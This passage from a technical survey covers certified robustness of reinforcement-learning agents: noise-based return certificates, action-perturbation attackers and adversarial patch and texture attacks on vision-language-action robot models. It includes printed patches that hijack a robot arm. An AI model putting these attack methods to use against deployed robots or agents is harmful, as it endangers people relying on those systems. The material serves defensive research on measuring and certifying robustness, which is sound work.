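CROP, the framework of Wu and colleagues, includes a bound on the expected return of an agent that draws one noise vector per step, as in policy smoothing. (Its tree search, by contrast, certifies an agent that averages Q-values, so the two certificates apply to different policies.) The bound rests on how fast the expected return can change. If returns lie between *J*_min and *J*_max, an attack of total length *B* lowers the expected return by at most

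$$\frac{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; B$$

Wu and colleagues set a budget of ε per step, so *B* is ε√*H* over *H* steps. They note that this bound may be loose. One reason is the constant, since the policy-smoothing theorem implies that half of it is enough. Another is that the formula uses only the average return, although an agent that almost never fails loses much less from a small shift.

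These certificates also offer a tighter bound on percentiles. By the policy-smoothing formula, the median return under an attack with *B* = σ is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy returns without an attack. For *B* = 2σ, it is at least about the 2nd percentile. A percentile bound is more useful when a few extreme returns would distort the average.

The original argument treats the attack as a fixed sequence of shifts to the noise, so it covers only attackers who choose their perturbations in advance. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same bounds hold against adaptive attackers.

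### ReCePS and its claim of tighter bounds

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), short for "reward certification for policy smoothed reinforcement learning", searches directly for the worst distribution of episodes. The set of distributions that attackers can produce in the presence of noise is hard to describe, so the method replaces it with a larger convex set, which contains every distribution within a certain f-divergence of the one produced by noise alone. An f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or total variation, measures how different two distributions are by averaging a convex function *f* of the ratio of their probabilities.

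The lowest expected return over this set has a dual form with only two unknown numbers, ν and η:

$$\max_{\nu>0,\,\eta}\; \nu\left(\eta - \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[f^*\left(\eta + \epsilon_D - \frac{J}{\nu}\right)\right]\right)$$

Here *J* is the return of an episode, ε_D is the permitted divergence, and *f*\* is the convex conjugate of *f*, defined by *f*\*(*x*) = max over *y* ≥ 0 of *xy* − *f*(*y*). The average is over episodes without an attack, so the agent can generate them by playing. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose ν and η and 10,000 new ones to compute the certificate with 99 per cent confidence. In principle, a poor choice of ν and η only loosens the bound.

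They report higher certified returns than policy smoothing in cart-pole and especially in Freeway, and the advantage grows with the budget. A better relaxation cannot be the reason, because no sound method that uses only the returns can beat the policy-smoothing formula added up over all thresholds. For any distribution of returns, we can construct a game that has this distribution by choosing the rewards so that the return depends only on the noise in the first number of the first observation, with higher noise giving a lower return. An attacker who adds *B* to that number lowers the expected return to exactly the policy-smoothing bound. A certificate computed from the returns alone must also hold in this game, so it cannot exceed that bound.

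The table compares several bounds for an agent that succeeds in 95 per cent of noisy episodes, with σ = 0.2 and exactly known probabilities. Each divergence limit is just large enough to include a Gaussian shifted by *B*.

| Bound on the success rate | *B* = 0.2 | *B* = 0.4 | *B* = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| KL divergence | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
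| CROP's bound on the expectation | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

For ℓ2 attacks, Mu and colleagues instead use a hockey-stick divergence with an adjustable parameter λ. With the best λ, its bound matches that of policy smoothing for a single success probability. For a return with many possible values, one λ cannot be ideal for every threshold, so the bound is equal to or looser than that of policy smoothing.

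Mu and colleagues argue that policy smoothing loses information by dividing the return into thresholds, but it loses none in cart-pole, where the return is a whole number from 1 to 200 and the method uses every value as a threshold. Their proof that ReCePS is at least as tight as policy smoothing also has a gap. Its last step replaces the average return with the random return of a single episode, which isn't valid inside a convex function.

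The reported gain most likely comes from a constraint in the optimisation. For the hockey-stick divergence, *f*\* becomes infinite if its argument exceeds 1, so η must stay below a limit set by the lowest possible return. The procedure uses sampled episodes, so only their returns enter the constraint. If bad episodes are rare, the lowest sampled return may be far above the lowest possible one.

In an extreme case, a cart-pole agent lasts 200 steps in every one of 11,000 sampled episodes, so the optimisation certifies a return of 200 for any attack budget. But the agent might fall at once whenever the first noise value exceeds 3.72σ, which happens in one episode out of 10,000. There is a one-in-three chance that the sample contains no such failure, yet an attacker with *B* = 5σ would reduce the average return to about 20.

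The reported results fit this explanation. The advantage over policy smoothing shrinks as σ grows, and more noise makes bad episodes more likely to appear in the sample. Mu and colleagues suggest instead that the advantage shrinks because more noise makes the estimated average less accurate. Repeating the experiment with the lowest possible return in the constraint would show how much of the gain remains. Some of it could be real if it came from handling sampling error better, since the margins that policy smoothing allows for this error lower its bounds substantially.

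ReCePS also gives certificates for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of all absolute changes, but with Gaussian noise they add nothing to the policy-smoothing certificates. An attack's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, so a policy-smoothing certificate for an ℓ2 budget of *B* already covers every attack with an ℓ1 budget of *B*. The worst attack in the theorem changes a single number by *B* and fits both budgets, so the two bounds are equal. The paper's formula for the total variation contains a misprint. For σ = 0.2 and a budget of 0.2, it gives 1.87 instead of the correct 0.38, although total variation cannot exceed 1.

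### Certificates that penalise variable returns

In their September 2026 extension of ReCePS, Li and colleagues replace the expected return with the exponential utility

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right], \qquad \beta < 0$$

where *R* is the return. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variability more. Take two cart-pole agents with an expected return of 120, one that always lasts 120 steps and one that lasts 200 steps in three episodes out of five and falls at once in the others. With β = −0.01, the first has a utility of 120 and the second only 73.

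Li and colleagues also varied β during training, independently of the β in the certificate. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certificates than ordinary training, even for the plain expected return. In the lunar lander task, certificates rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

The machine-replacement task suggests why this might happen. A machine wears out gradually. Repairing it early costs 2, and repairing it after it breaks down costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. A false reading is then less likely to change the decision to repair a badly worn machine. If the threshold is too low, the agent pays for too many repairs.

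This explanation is plausible, but the certificates support it less than they seem to. Li and colleagues solve the same kind of optimisation from sampled returns, so the doubt about rare bad episodes applies to their certificates too. Risk-averse training reduces the spread of the returns, which could raise the lowest sampled return, and so the computed bound, whether or not the true worst case improves. They report the advantage mainly at large budgets. In the lunar lander task, σ is 0.05 and the budgets go up to 1, or 20σ. With 10,000 sampled episodes, a sound certificate would already be close to the lowest possible return at a budget of 0.3, or 6σ.

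The printed limit on the hockey-stick divergence is also wrong unless σ = 0.5, the value in the machine-replacement task. For σ = 0.05, a budget of 0.1 and a divergence parameter of 2, it gives 0.007, but the correct value is 0.565. A calculation with the printed value would leave out most of the attacks it should cover.

Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, because this affects everything that follows. This reason alone does not justify a certificate against attacks on later steps. For Gaussian noise, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues justifies such a certificate by proving that no attack spread over the episode can move the distribution further, in the relevant sense, than an attack on the first observation alone.

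### Training for a higher certificate

Policy smoothing needs an agent that plays well with noisy observations. Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with the same noise. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (CAMP stands for "certified-radius-maximizing policy") adds a training term that widens the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values under noise, because a wider gap makes the action harder to change.

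Adding this term directly to Q-learning made the network overestimate its Q-values. CAMP therefore trains two networks. A reference network learns the task in the usual way, and the agent's network learns to prefer the same actions while widening the gap. In the Atari games, the reference network finishes training first and stays fixed.

Each certificate applies the policy-smoothing theorem to 10,000 episodes. CAMP improved the certified return most in cart-pole with five observations and σ = 0.4, doubling it for budgets from 0.2 to 1.0. It also clearly outperformed training with noise alone in a highway-driving task, but the gains in Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist were smaller. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most tasks, for example 28 GPU-hours instead of 13 in one-round Pong.

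A policy-smoothing certificate depends only on the returns an agent earns under noise, so CAMP can raise it only by making the agent play better under noise. At large budgets, a modest improvement can double the certificate. For example, at *B* = 2.5σ, raising the success rate from 90 to 96 per cent raises the guarantee from 0.11 to 0.23. At small budgets, the certificate can double only if the other agent plays poorly under noise. If CAMP doubled the certificate at *B* = 0.2, the other agent's certificate was at most 100, because the maximum return is 200 points. That agent therefore averaged no more than about 140 points even without an attack.

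The measured gaps between the top two Q-values also show that CAMP did not make every decision robust. Across 10,000 episodes of cart-pole, the smallest gap was at most about 0.0002 for every CAMP agent, although gaps close to zero are unavoidable where the agent switches between left and right.

For images, the budgets in these tests are very small. CAMP's Atari agents use σ = 0.05 or 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the improvement in Pong is clearest for budgets between about 0.04 and 0.25 for the whole episode. Changing every pixel of a single 84-by-84 frame by one brightness level uses 84/255 = 0.33. The action certificates for SA-DQN and RADIAL allowed a change of that size in every frame. An episode-wide budget permits a larger change to a few pixels, but budgets this small do not cover even one frame of the faint, widespread noise in the earlier tests.

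### When the certified policy is not the one in use

The noise that makes a certificate possible can also badly degrade the policy's performance. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (May 2026), Ahmed trained four agents to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without colliding. All four use the same network, and each observes a 5-by-5 window with separate layers for obstacles, other agents and a hint towards its goal. One agent's wrong move can block a neighbour and jam the whole team.

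With ordinary training, 95.8 per cent of agents reached their goals. A one-step attack that could change each input by 0.20 reduced this to 2.5 per cent. Ahmed then trained the network on attacked observations and added a term that rewards a larger certified radius for single decisions. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its third column shows the lowest rate across 21 attack settings.

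| Training | No attack | Worst attack tried | Average certified radius (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 2.5 | 0.088 |
| On attacked observations | 96.7 | 59.2 | 0.139 |
| The same, with the radius term during reinforcement learning | 95.0 | 77.5 | 0.141 |
| The same, with the radius term added afterwards by imitation | 57.5 | 0.8 | 0.207 |

The radii apply to a smoothed version of each policy, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the observation with σ = 0.1. Smoothing lowers the success rate without an attack to about 65 per cent, so Ahmed deploys the unsmoothed policies and uses the radius only as a rough check on training. He states that the radius does not certify the deployed policy.

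A certificate for the smoothed policy may not hold for the unsmoothed network, which may choose a wrong action in a small region of observations. Random noise seldom lands in that region, so the wrong action has little effect on the vote and the certified radius can be large. An attacker on the unsmoothed policy can target the region directly.

The radius is not a reliable guide to robustness here either. The policy with the largest radius did worst under attack. Ahmed explains that it had learned by imitation and reached states that its teacher's demonstrations had not covered. The second and third policies have almost the same radius, but their success under the worst attack differs by 18 percentage points.

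Even if the agents used the smoothed policies, the certificates would not cover the attacks in the table. Changing all 75 inputs by 0.20 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.73, about 12 times the average radius of the third policy. With 500 noisy copies and the chosen confidence level, the test could return a radius of at most 0.22. Each radius also applies to only one decision by one agent, while a team makes up to 256 decisions in an episode of 64 steps.

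Ahmed repeated the test with a ten-step attack from five random starting points, which should be stronger than the one-step attack. But at the same limit of 0.20, the ordinary policy still succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent under the one-step attack. A search that misses such a damaging attack on one policy may also miss one on the others, so the best policy's true worst case may be well below 77.5 per cent.

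## Perturbed actions

An attacker can change the agent's action before it reaches the motors, without altering the observations. The agent sees the true state and chooses its usual action, but the robot carries out a different one. Ordinary faults can have the same effect. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of failing actuators and patients who forget or exceed the dose that an agent recommends.

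### Three kinds of attacker

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined the two standard forms. In the probabilistic form, the attacker's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the noisy form, which needs continuous actions, the motors receive a mixture of the agent's action *a* and the attacker's action *b*:

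$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b$$

The probabilistic form resembles a sudden push, and the noisy form resembles a constant force such as extra weight. A common variant of the noisy form adds a disturbance δ to the action, where each component of δ has magnitude at most ε.

A third attacker may replace the action outright, but at no more than *K* steps of the episode. Researchers call this an ℓ0 budget because it limits the number of changes but not their size.

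Tessler and colleagues proved that an agent never needs to act at random to do its best against the probabilistic attacker, but may need to against the noisy one. Suppose the reward under the noisy attacker is the size of the executed action, |0.5*a* + 0.5*b*|, where the agent chooses *a* and the attacker chooses *b*, both between −1 and 1. If the agent always plays 1, the attacker plays −1 and the reward is 0. If the agent plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average reward is 0.5 whatever *b* the attacker fixes in advance. But an attacker who sees the agent's choice first can still reduce the reward to 0. A certificate for a random policy therefore has to state whether the attacker sees each action before disturbing it, as someone who intercepts the signal to the motors probably does.

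### The worst case without a relaxation

To find the worst false observation, a verifier has to search over the policy network's inputs. An action attack changes the network's output, so the verifier can run the network once on the true state and search over actions instead, without a convex relaxation of the network.

Let *V*(*s*) be the worst-case return from state *s*, and let *Q*(*s*,*a*) be the worst-case return if the motors execute *a* now and the attacker stays active afterwards. For the probabilistic attacker,

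$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \alpha \min_b Q(s,b)$$

This is a Bellman recursion, which defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it. For a bounded disturbance, the second line becomes

$$V(s) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a+\delta)\big]$$

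In this version the attacker chooses δ without seeing the agent's random choice. If the attacker does see it, the minimum over δ goes inside the average.

The attacker with *K* replacements needs a separate value for each number *k* of replacements left:

$$V_k(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\min\big\{Q_k(s,a),\; \min_b Q_{k-1}(s,b)\big\}\Big]$$

At each step, this attacker either lets the action through or uses up one replacement.

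As with observation attacks, repeating the update gives the exact worst-case return when there are few states and actions and the transition rule is known.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9 and no time limit. Without an attack, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose an attacker then takes control with probability α = 0.1 at each step. If a bad action only forfeits that step's reward, the return *V* satisfies *V* = 0.9 + 0.9*V*, so *V* = 9. If a bad action also ends the episode, then *V* = 0.9(1 + 0.9*V*), so *V* = 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74.

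| Attacker | Bad action forfeits one reward | Bad action also ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Replaces the action with probability 0.1 | 9 | 4.74 |
| Replaces one action | 9 | 0 |
| Replaces three actions | 7.29 | 0 |
| Disturbance too small to cause a bad action | 10 | 10 |
| Disturbance large enough to cause one | 0 | 0 |

Replacing one action with certainty is no worse than replacing each action with 10 per cent probability when mistakes do little harm, but it is far worse when mistakes are fatal.

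### Where the looseness goes

In larger problems, looseness comes from the transition rule and from learned values. If the rule is unknown, the agent must estimate it. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, ARRLC, does this for problems small enough to store in a table. It plays episodes in a simulator, sometimes replacing its action with a harmful one, and keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value. With high probability, the worst-case return of its policy lies between the two estimates, so the pessimistic one is a certificate. More data narrows the gap between them. Halving the permitted distance from the best possible worst-case return requires about four times as many episodes, and doubling the episode length requires about eight times as many. Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches a known lower bound on the number of episodes any algorithm needs.

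When there are too many states for a table, a neural network has to approximate *Q*. If the network's values violate the recursion by up to *e*, they can be wrong by as much as *e*/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a violation of 0.1 can produce an error of 10. To get a certificate, a verifier would have to bound the violation over every state and action, including states the agent reaches only under attack.

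If the equations of motion are known, a verifier can compute reachable sets without using learned values. CLIPPER, for instance, already allows a bounded disturbance in the physics, and a disturbed action is a special case. But the attack makes many states possible from the second step on, so the verifier has to bound the policy network over a set of states, which again requires a relaxation of the network.

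### Treating a false observation as a disturbed action

An action certificate can also cover observation attacks. Suppose a policy with continuous actions has Lipschitz constant *L*, so that changing the observation by ε changes the action by at most *L*ε. An observation attack of size ε then has the same effect on the environment as an action attack of size at most *L*ε. A certificate against every action attack of size up to *L*ε therefore covers every observation attack of size ε.

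The reverse does not hold. A policy that always outputs the same action has *L* = 0, so false observations cannot harm it, but an action attack can.

The conversion is exact for the controller *u* = −0.5*x* from the discussion of reachable sets. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, so an observation attack of 0.1 becomes an action attack of 0.05. Under either attack, the state can stay about 0.1 away from zero.

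For most policies, using the Lipschitz constant to convert an observation attack into an action attack overestimates what the attacker can do. For example, a controller that outputs 10*x*, cut off at −1 and 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so an observation attack of 0.05 is treated as an action attack of 0.5 in every state. But when *x* is above 0.15, the false observation is still above 0.1 and the output stays at 1. The action certificate still has to allow for an output of 0.5 there, which no observation attack of that size can cause.

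The action attacker can also choose directions that the policy never would. If a robot's two wheels receive the same speed, computed from one distance reading, a false reading can make the robot drive faster or slower but cannot make it turn. An action attacker can make it turn by speeding up one wheel and slowing down the other. For deep networks, the usual layer-by-layer bound on *L* is also very loose.

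A tighter conversion gives each state its own set of possible actions, as WocaR-RL does. Xu and colleagues use the same idea for perturbations that are correlated over time. Their update takes the worst action that the attack can induce in each state, and they prove that repeated updates converge. But finding these sets requires bounds on the policy network, so this conversion, unlike the looser one, needs a relaxation.

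For a deep Q-network, *L* does not help, because the action either stays the same or changes completely. The attacker who can replace *K* actions is more useful. If every episode that an observation attacker can cause contains at most *K* decisions without an action certificate, the observation attacker can change at most *K* actions.

For a stochastic policy, the α that a probabilistic attacker needs to match the effect of a false observation depends on the proportional fall in an action's probability. Suppose a false observation lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.45. The attacker needs α = 0.1 to do the same, because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the probability instead falls from 0.05 to 0, the attacker needs α = 1, although the absolute change is also 0.05.

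Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that action attacks are harder to carry out than observation attacks, because the agent sees their effect and corrects it at the next step. This is plausible if false observations can make the agent do anything while the action budget is small. But when the observation budget is ε and the action budget is *L*ε, the best action attack does at least as much harm as the best observation attack.

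### ReCePS and deliberate mistakes

ReCePS, the noise-based method of Mu and colleagues, also has a version for attacks on discrete actions. They describe it as the first to certify an ℓ0 budget on actions. Gaussian noise doesn't suit discrete choices such as left or right, so the method instead makes the agent take the worst action with probability *p* at each step.

The mistakes are necessary because the certificate relies on episodes without an attack. If the agent never made a mistake, those episodes would not show how well it recovers from one.

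If an attacker changes one intended push of a cart-pole agent with *p* = 0.16 before the agent's random draw, the chance of the wrong push at that step rises from 0.16 to 0.84, a factor of 5.25. No outcome of the episode can become more than 5.25 times as likely. An agent that drops the pole in 5 per cent of episodes without an attack will therefore drop it in at most 26 per cent of episodes with one. A second changed action multiplies the limit by 5.25 again, raising it above 100 per cent. With *p* = 0.3 the factor is only 2.33, and with the same 5 per cent baseline the limits for one, two and three changed actions are 12, 27 and 64 per cent.

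ReCePS measures the change with a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of this factor, and finds the lowest return by convex optimisation. Averaging can help when the budget is large. In the example with *p* = 0.3, the divergence of order 2 gives a limit of 24 per cent for one changed action, which is worse than the 12 per cent above, but it still gives a guarantee against five changed actions. Mu and colleagues tune the order to get the best certificate.

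Mu and colleagues tested cart-pole agents with *p* = 0.16 and *p* = 0.3 and found that more deliberate mistakes made the policy more robust. The attack they used for comparison intervenes only when the best action is worth much more than the worst one. Their theorem assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over all the other actions, but the tested agents play the worst action when they make a mistake. The two rules are the same in cart-pole, which has only two actions, but can differ in Freeway, for which they also published test code.

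The cost in clean return can be high. With *p* = 0.3, a cart-pole agent pushes the wrong way in about 60 of 200 steps, and no certificate can exceed the return it earns while doing so. In effect, the agent does to itself what a probabilistic attacker with α = *p* would do. The earlier example shows the price when a bad action forfeits one reward:

| Probability of a deliberate mistake | Return without an attack | Return with one changed action |
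|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.16 | 8.4 | 7.72 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 6.6 |

An agent that makes more mistakes loses less to the attacker but earns a lower return when there is no attack. If a bad action ends the episode, mistakes with *p* = 0.3 raise the return under one changed action from 0 to 0.81 but lower the return without an attack from 10 to 1.89.

An attacker who acts after the random draw, for example by controlling the motors directly, can always force the bad action. The calculation above does not cover this attacker. In the version where a bad action is fatal, the return is then 0 for every *p*.

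### Training against action attacks

Many more papers train agents to withstand action attacks than certify agents against them. Tessler and colleagues trained a second network as the attacker alongside the agent. Most of their simulated robots did better than they did with ordinary training, even without disturbances, but on an inverted pendulum the probabilistic version of the method did worse. They suggest that the attacker may have been too strong for the agent to learn the task. They also call the method a heuristic when it uses neural networks, because their convergence proof no longer applies.

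Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) attacked the engine commands of a simulated lunar lander in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*. The ordinary agent's average score fell from 2.21 to 0.74, where scores below 1 mean that the lander crashed or flew away. An agent trained under attack scored 2.21 without an attack and 2.39 with one. An attacker can always do nothing, so a worst-case attack would not raise the agent's expected score. Either this attack was far from the worst case for the trained agent, or chance affected the scores.

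A learned attacker can also be weaker than the best possible attacker. Lee and colleagues trained attackers to steer a simulated robot to goals the attacker chose. One attacker saw only the robot's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal, and it succeeded 11.1 times per episode. Another also saw everything the robot observed but succeeded only 6.2 times. Extra information cannot weaken the best possible attacker, so the second attacker must not have learned the best attack available to it.

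In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoid training a separate attacker. Their method trains a network to satisfy the recursion for bounded disturbances, then improves the policy against the worst disturbance according to that network. A second network estimates the ordinary return, so that the agent also learns to perform well without an attack. When the two goals conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of each update.

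The table compares this method with TD3, a standard training algorithm. The short-sighted attack minimises the ordinary Q-value, which assumes no further attacks, while the far-sighted attack minimises the Q-value from the recursion.

| Robot | Training | No attack | Random disturbance | Short-sighted attack | Far-sighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 3,435 | 719 |
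| Ant | Nie and colleagues | 6,228 | 5,793 | 4,928 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 1,938 | 740 |
| Walker2d | Nie and colleagues | 4,725 | 4,713 | 4,006 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 1,110 | 621 |
| Hopper | Nie and colleagues | 3,618 | 3,433 | 2,554 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 5,984 | 2,941 |
| HalfCheetah | Nie and colleagues | 12,088 | 11,036 | 7,786 | 3,228 |

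Random disturbances reduced the ordinary Ant agent's return by 2 per cent, while the far-sighted attack reduced it by 87 per cent. The new method clearly helped on Ant. On HalfCheetah, its advantage under the far-sighted attack was 287 points, but each of the two scores had a reported uncertainty of more than 400, so the difference may be due to chance. The methods of Tessler and colleagues scored much lower on HalfCheetah in the same tests, with 1,461 points without an attack and 676 under the far-sighted one.

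Nie and colleagues prove that the exact recursion converges to the worst-case return, but the trained network, like WocaR-RL's, only estimates it. The method searches for the worst disturbance by projected gradient descent, which can fail to find it and so make the estimate too high. The attacks in the table use the same kind of network and search, so they may also miss a weakness that the training missed.

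*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adapts the attack during training to reduce the loss in ordinary performance, but it also reports robustness in experiments rather than a proved bound. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) describes research on action attacks and defences as limited.

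Certified results are rarer still, and few, if any, certificates of return against action attacks on neural-network agents have followed ReCePS since 2024. Li and colleagues' September 2026 review of certification methods lists only ReCePS for ℓ0 budgets, and their extension of ReCePS covers only attacks on observations.

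## Patches and textures in camera images

A sticker on a table can fill a small part of a robot's camera image with any pattern its maker likes. In a patch attack, the attacker replaces one connected region of the image and leaves the rest alone. If *x* is the true image, δ the patch, and *m* a map that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the agent sees

$$\hat x = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

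where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The budget limits only the size of the region. Every pixel inside it can take any value, so the patch may be obvious to a person. The defender does not know where the patch is, and its location can change from one image to the next as the camera or the patch moves.

Most recent patch attacks target vision-language-action (VLA) models. These networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output the movements of a robot arm. They learn mainly from recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but a certificate is for a fixed policy, regardless of how it was trained. If completing the task earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the success rate is the expected return.

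### Why norm-based certificates do not reach a patch

VLA models usually receive images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 38-by-38 patch can change 4,332 values by up to 1 each, moving the image an ℓ2 distance of up to √4332, or about 66. The Pong certificates in the section on random noise used budgets of around 0.25 for a whole episode. Even with 10,000 perfect episodes, policy smoothing would need a σ of about 21 to guarantee a success rate of one half against a single patched image, and that much noise would completely obscure the image.

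The ℓ∞ norm is no better suited to patches, because a patch needs ε = 1 and the ball of that radius contains every possible image. A limit on the number of changed pixels describes a patch more closely. But a limit of 1,444 pixels also lets the attacker scatter the changes over the whole image, so the certificate would have to cover many attacks that no sticker can produce.

Interval bounds can describe a patch exactly if its location is known. The verifier lets the 4,332 covered values range from 0 to 1 and fixes all the others. However, a 38-by-38 patch has 187 × 187 = 34,969 possible locations, and each needs its own calculation. The verifier could instead use 25 larger squares of 75 by 75 pixels, placed so that every possible patch lies inside one of them. Each calculation would then leave 16,875 values free, which makes the bounds on a large network very loose.

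### Masks and votes in image classification

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues nevertheless made interval bounds work for small image classifiers by training the networks to have good bounds against patches. Other researchers found ways to remove the patch instead of bounding its effect.

Levine and Feizi's 2020 ablation method classifies an image many times, showing the network only a narrow vertical band each time, and chooses the label with the most votes. Suppose there are 224 bands, each 25 pixels wide. A patch 38 pixels wide touches at most 38 + 25 − 1 = 62 of them, so it can change at most 62 votes. A label that leads by more than 124 votes wins whatever the patch contains. This works for classification because a narrow band often shows enough of an object to identify it. The method is harder to apply to a robot arm, which needs to know where things are and whose continuous actions can't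 simply be counted as votes.

PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) hides part of the image with masks. At least one mask in its set covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. The method applies a first mask, then adds each of the others in turn as a second mask. If the first mask covers the patch, the network receives only clean content, and the label should stay the same under every second mask. Otherwise, one of the second masks covers the patch and should restore the correct label, so the second masks cannot all produce the same wrong label.

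The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A finite number of network evaluations is enough to check this in advance, and the certificate then covers every patch within the size limit.

### Attacks on robot policies

Most studies of attacks on VLA models use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) introduced patches that raised the average failure rate of OpenVLA, a widely used open model, to as much as 100 per cent. The attacker needed all of the model's weights.

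Later attacks needed less access to the target model. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced EDPA, which uses only the parts of the network that encode the image and the instruction. It searches for a patch that moves the encoded image far from its clean version and disturbs its match with the instruction. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trained a patch on OpenVLA and used it against other models that the attacker couldn't access.

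*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the surface colours of the object the robot has to handle. The standard simulator cannot calculate how a change in texture affects the robot's actions, so *Tex3D* renders the object with a second program that can, then pastes it into the simulated scene. The attack gives most weight to critical moments such as the grasp. The table shows average success rates (%) over the four suites.

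| Attack | Source | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, using the model's encoders | Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 74.7 | 0 |
| | | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2 | 35.2 |
| | | π0 | 85.4 | 53.9 |
| Patch trained on OpenVLA | *When Robots Obey the Patch* | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3 | 5.8 |
| | | π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Object texture | Chen and colleagues | OpenVLA | 75.9 | 11.9 |
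| | | OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 24.0 |
| | | π0 | 95.4 | 28.2 |
| | | π0.5 | 97.2 | 30.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, which helps explain why a patch made for one works so well on the other. The π models have a different design, and the same patch barely affected π0. Part of the damage comes from covering the scene. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 53.3 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT's to 85.7 per cent.

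A flat patch is less effective when viewed from another angle. Chen and colleagues found that changing the camera angle reduced the failure rate under a flat patch from 100 to 67.4 per cent, while the failure rate under their textures stayed above 80 per cent.

Printed patches also work on real robots. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues let the attacker see only the opening frames of an episode before finalising the patch. An 18-centimetre printed patch reduced the robot's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials per condition. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a robot arm that, when a printed patch came into view, moved to a position chosen by the attacker and stayed there until the patch was taken away, then resumed its task.

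Adversarial training protects only partly against patches. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder on patched images, which lowered the average failure rate under their own attack from 100 to 66 per cent. Under the strongest attack from 2024, the retrained model still failed in 78 per cent of episodes.

### How CertVLA checks an action

CertVLA, published in August 2026, extends double masking to continuous actions and whole episodes. The first requirement is a set of masks that can hide any permitted patch. Let the patch be at most *P* pixels wide, and let square masks of width *M* start every *s* pixels. The last mask to start at or before the patch's left edge starts at most *s* − 1 pixels before it. At least *M* − (*s* − 1) pixels of that mask therefore lie to the right of the patch's edge, and the mask hides the patch's full width if

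$$P \le M - s + 1$$

The same argument applies to the height. With *P* = 38 and *M* = 75, the spacing can be up to 38 pixels. A 224-pixel image then needs five positions in each direction, or 25 masks.

A VLA model usually plans a short series of actions, called a chunk, each time it receives an image. CertVLA checks each chunk as follows:

1. It hides the part of the image under mask *i* and computes the chunk A_i. It does this for every mask.
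2. It adds a second mask *j* and computes A_ij, for every pair.
3. It measures the difference between A_i and A_ij and divides it by Q_ij, the 95th percentile of the same difference on clean images. The result is the score z_ij.
4. It accepts mask *i* as an "anchor" if z_ij is at most a threshold τ for every second mask *j*. The robot then executes A_i.
5. If no mask qualifies, the robot executes a fallback action and the episode loses its certificate.

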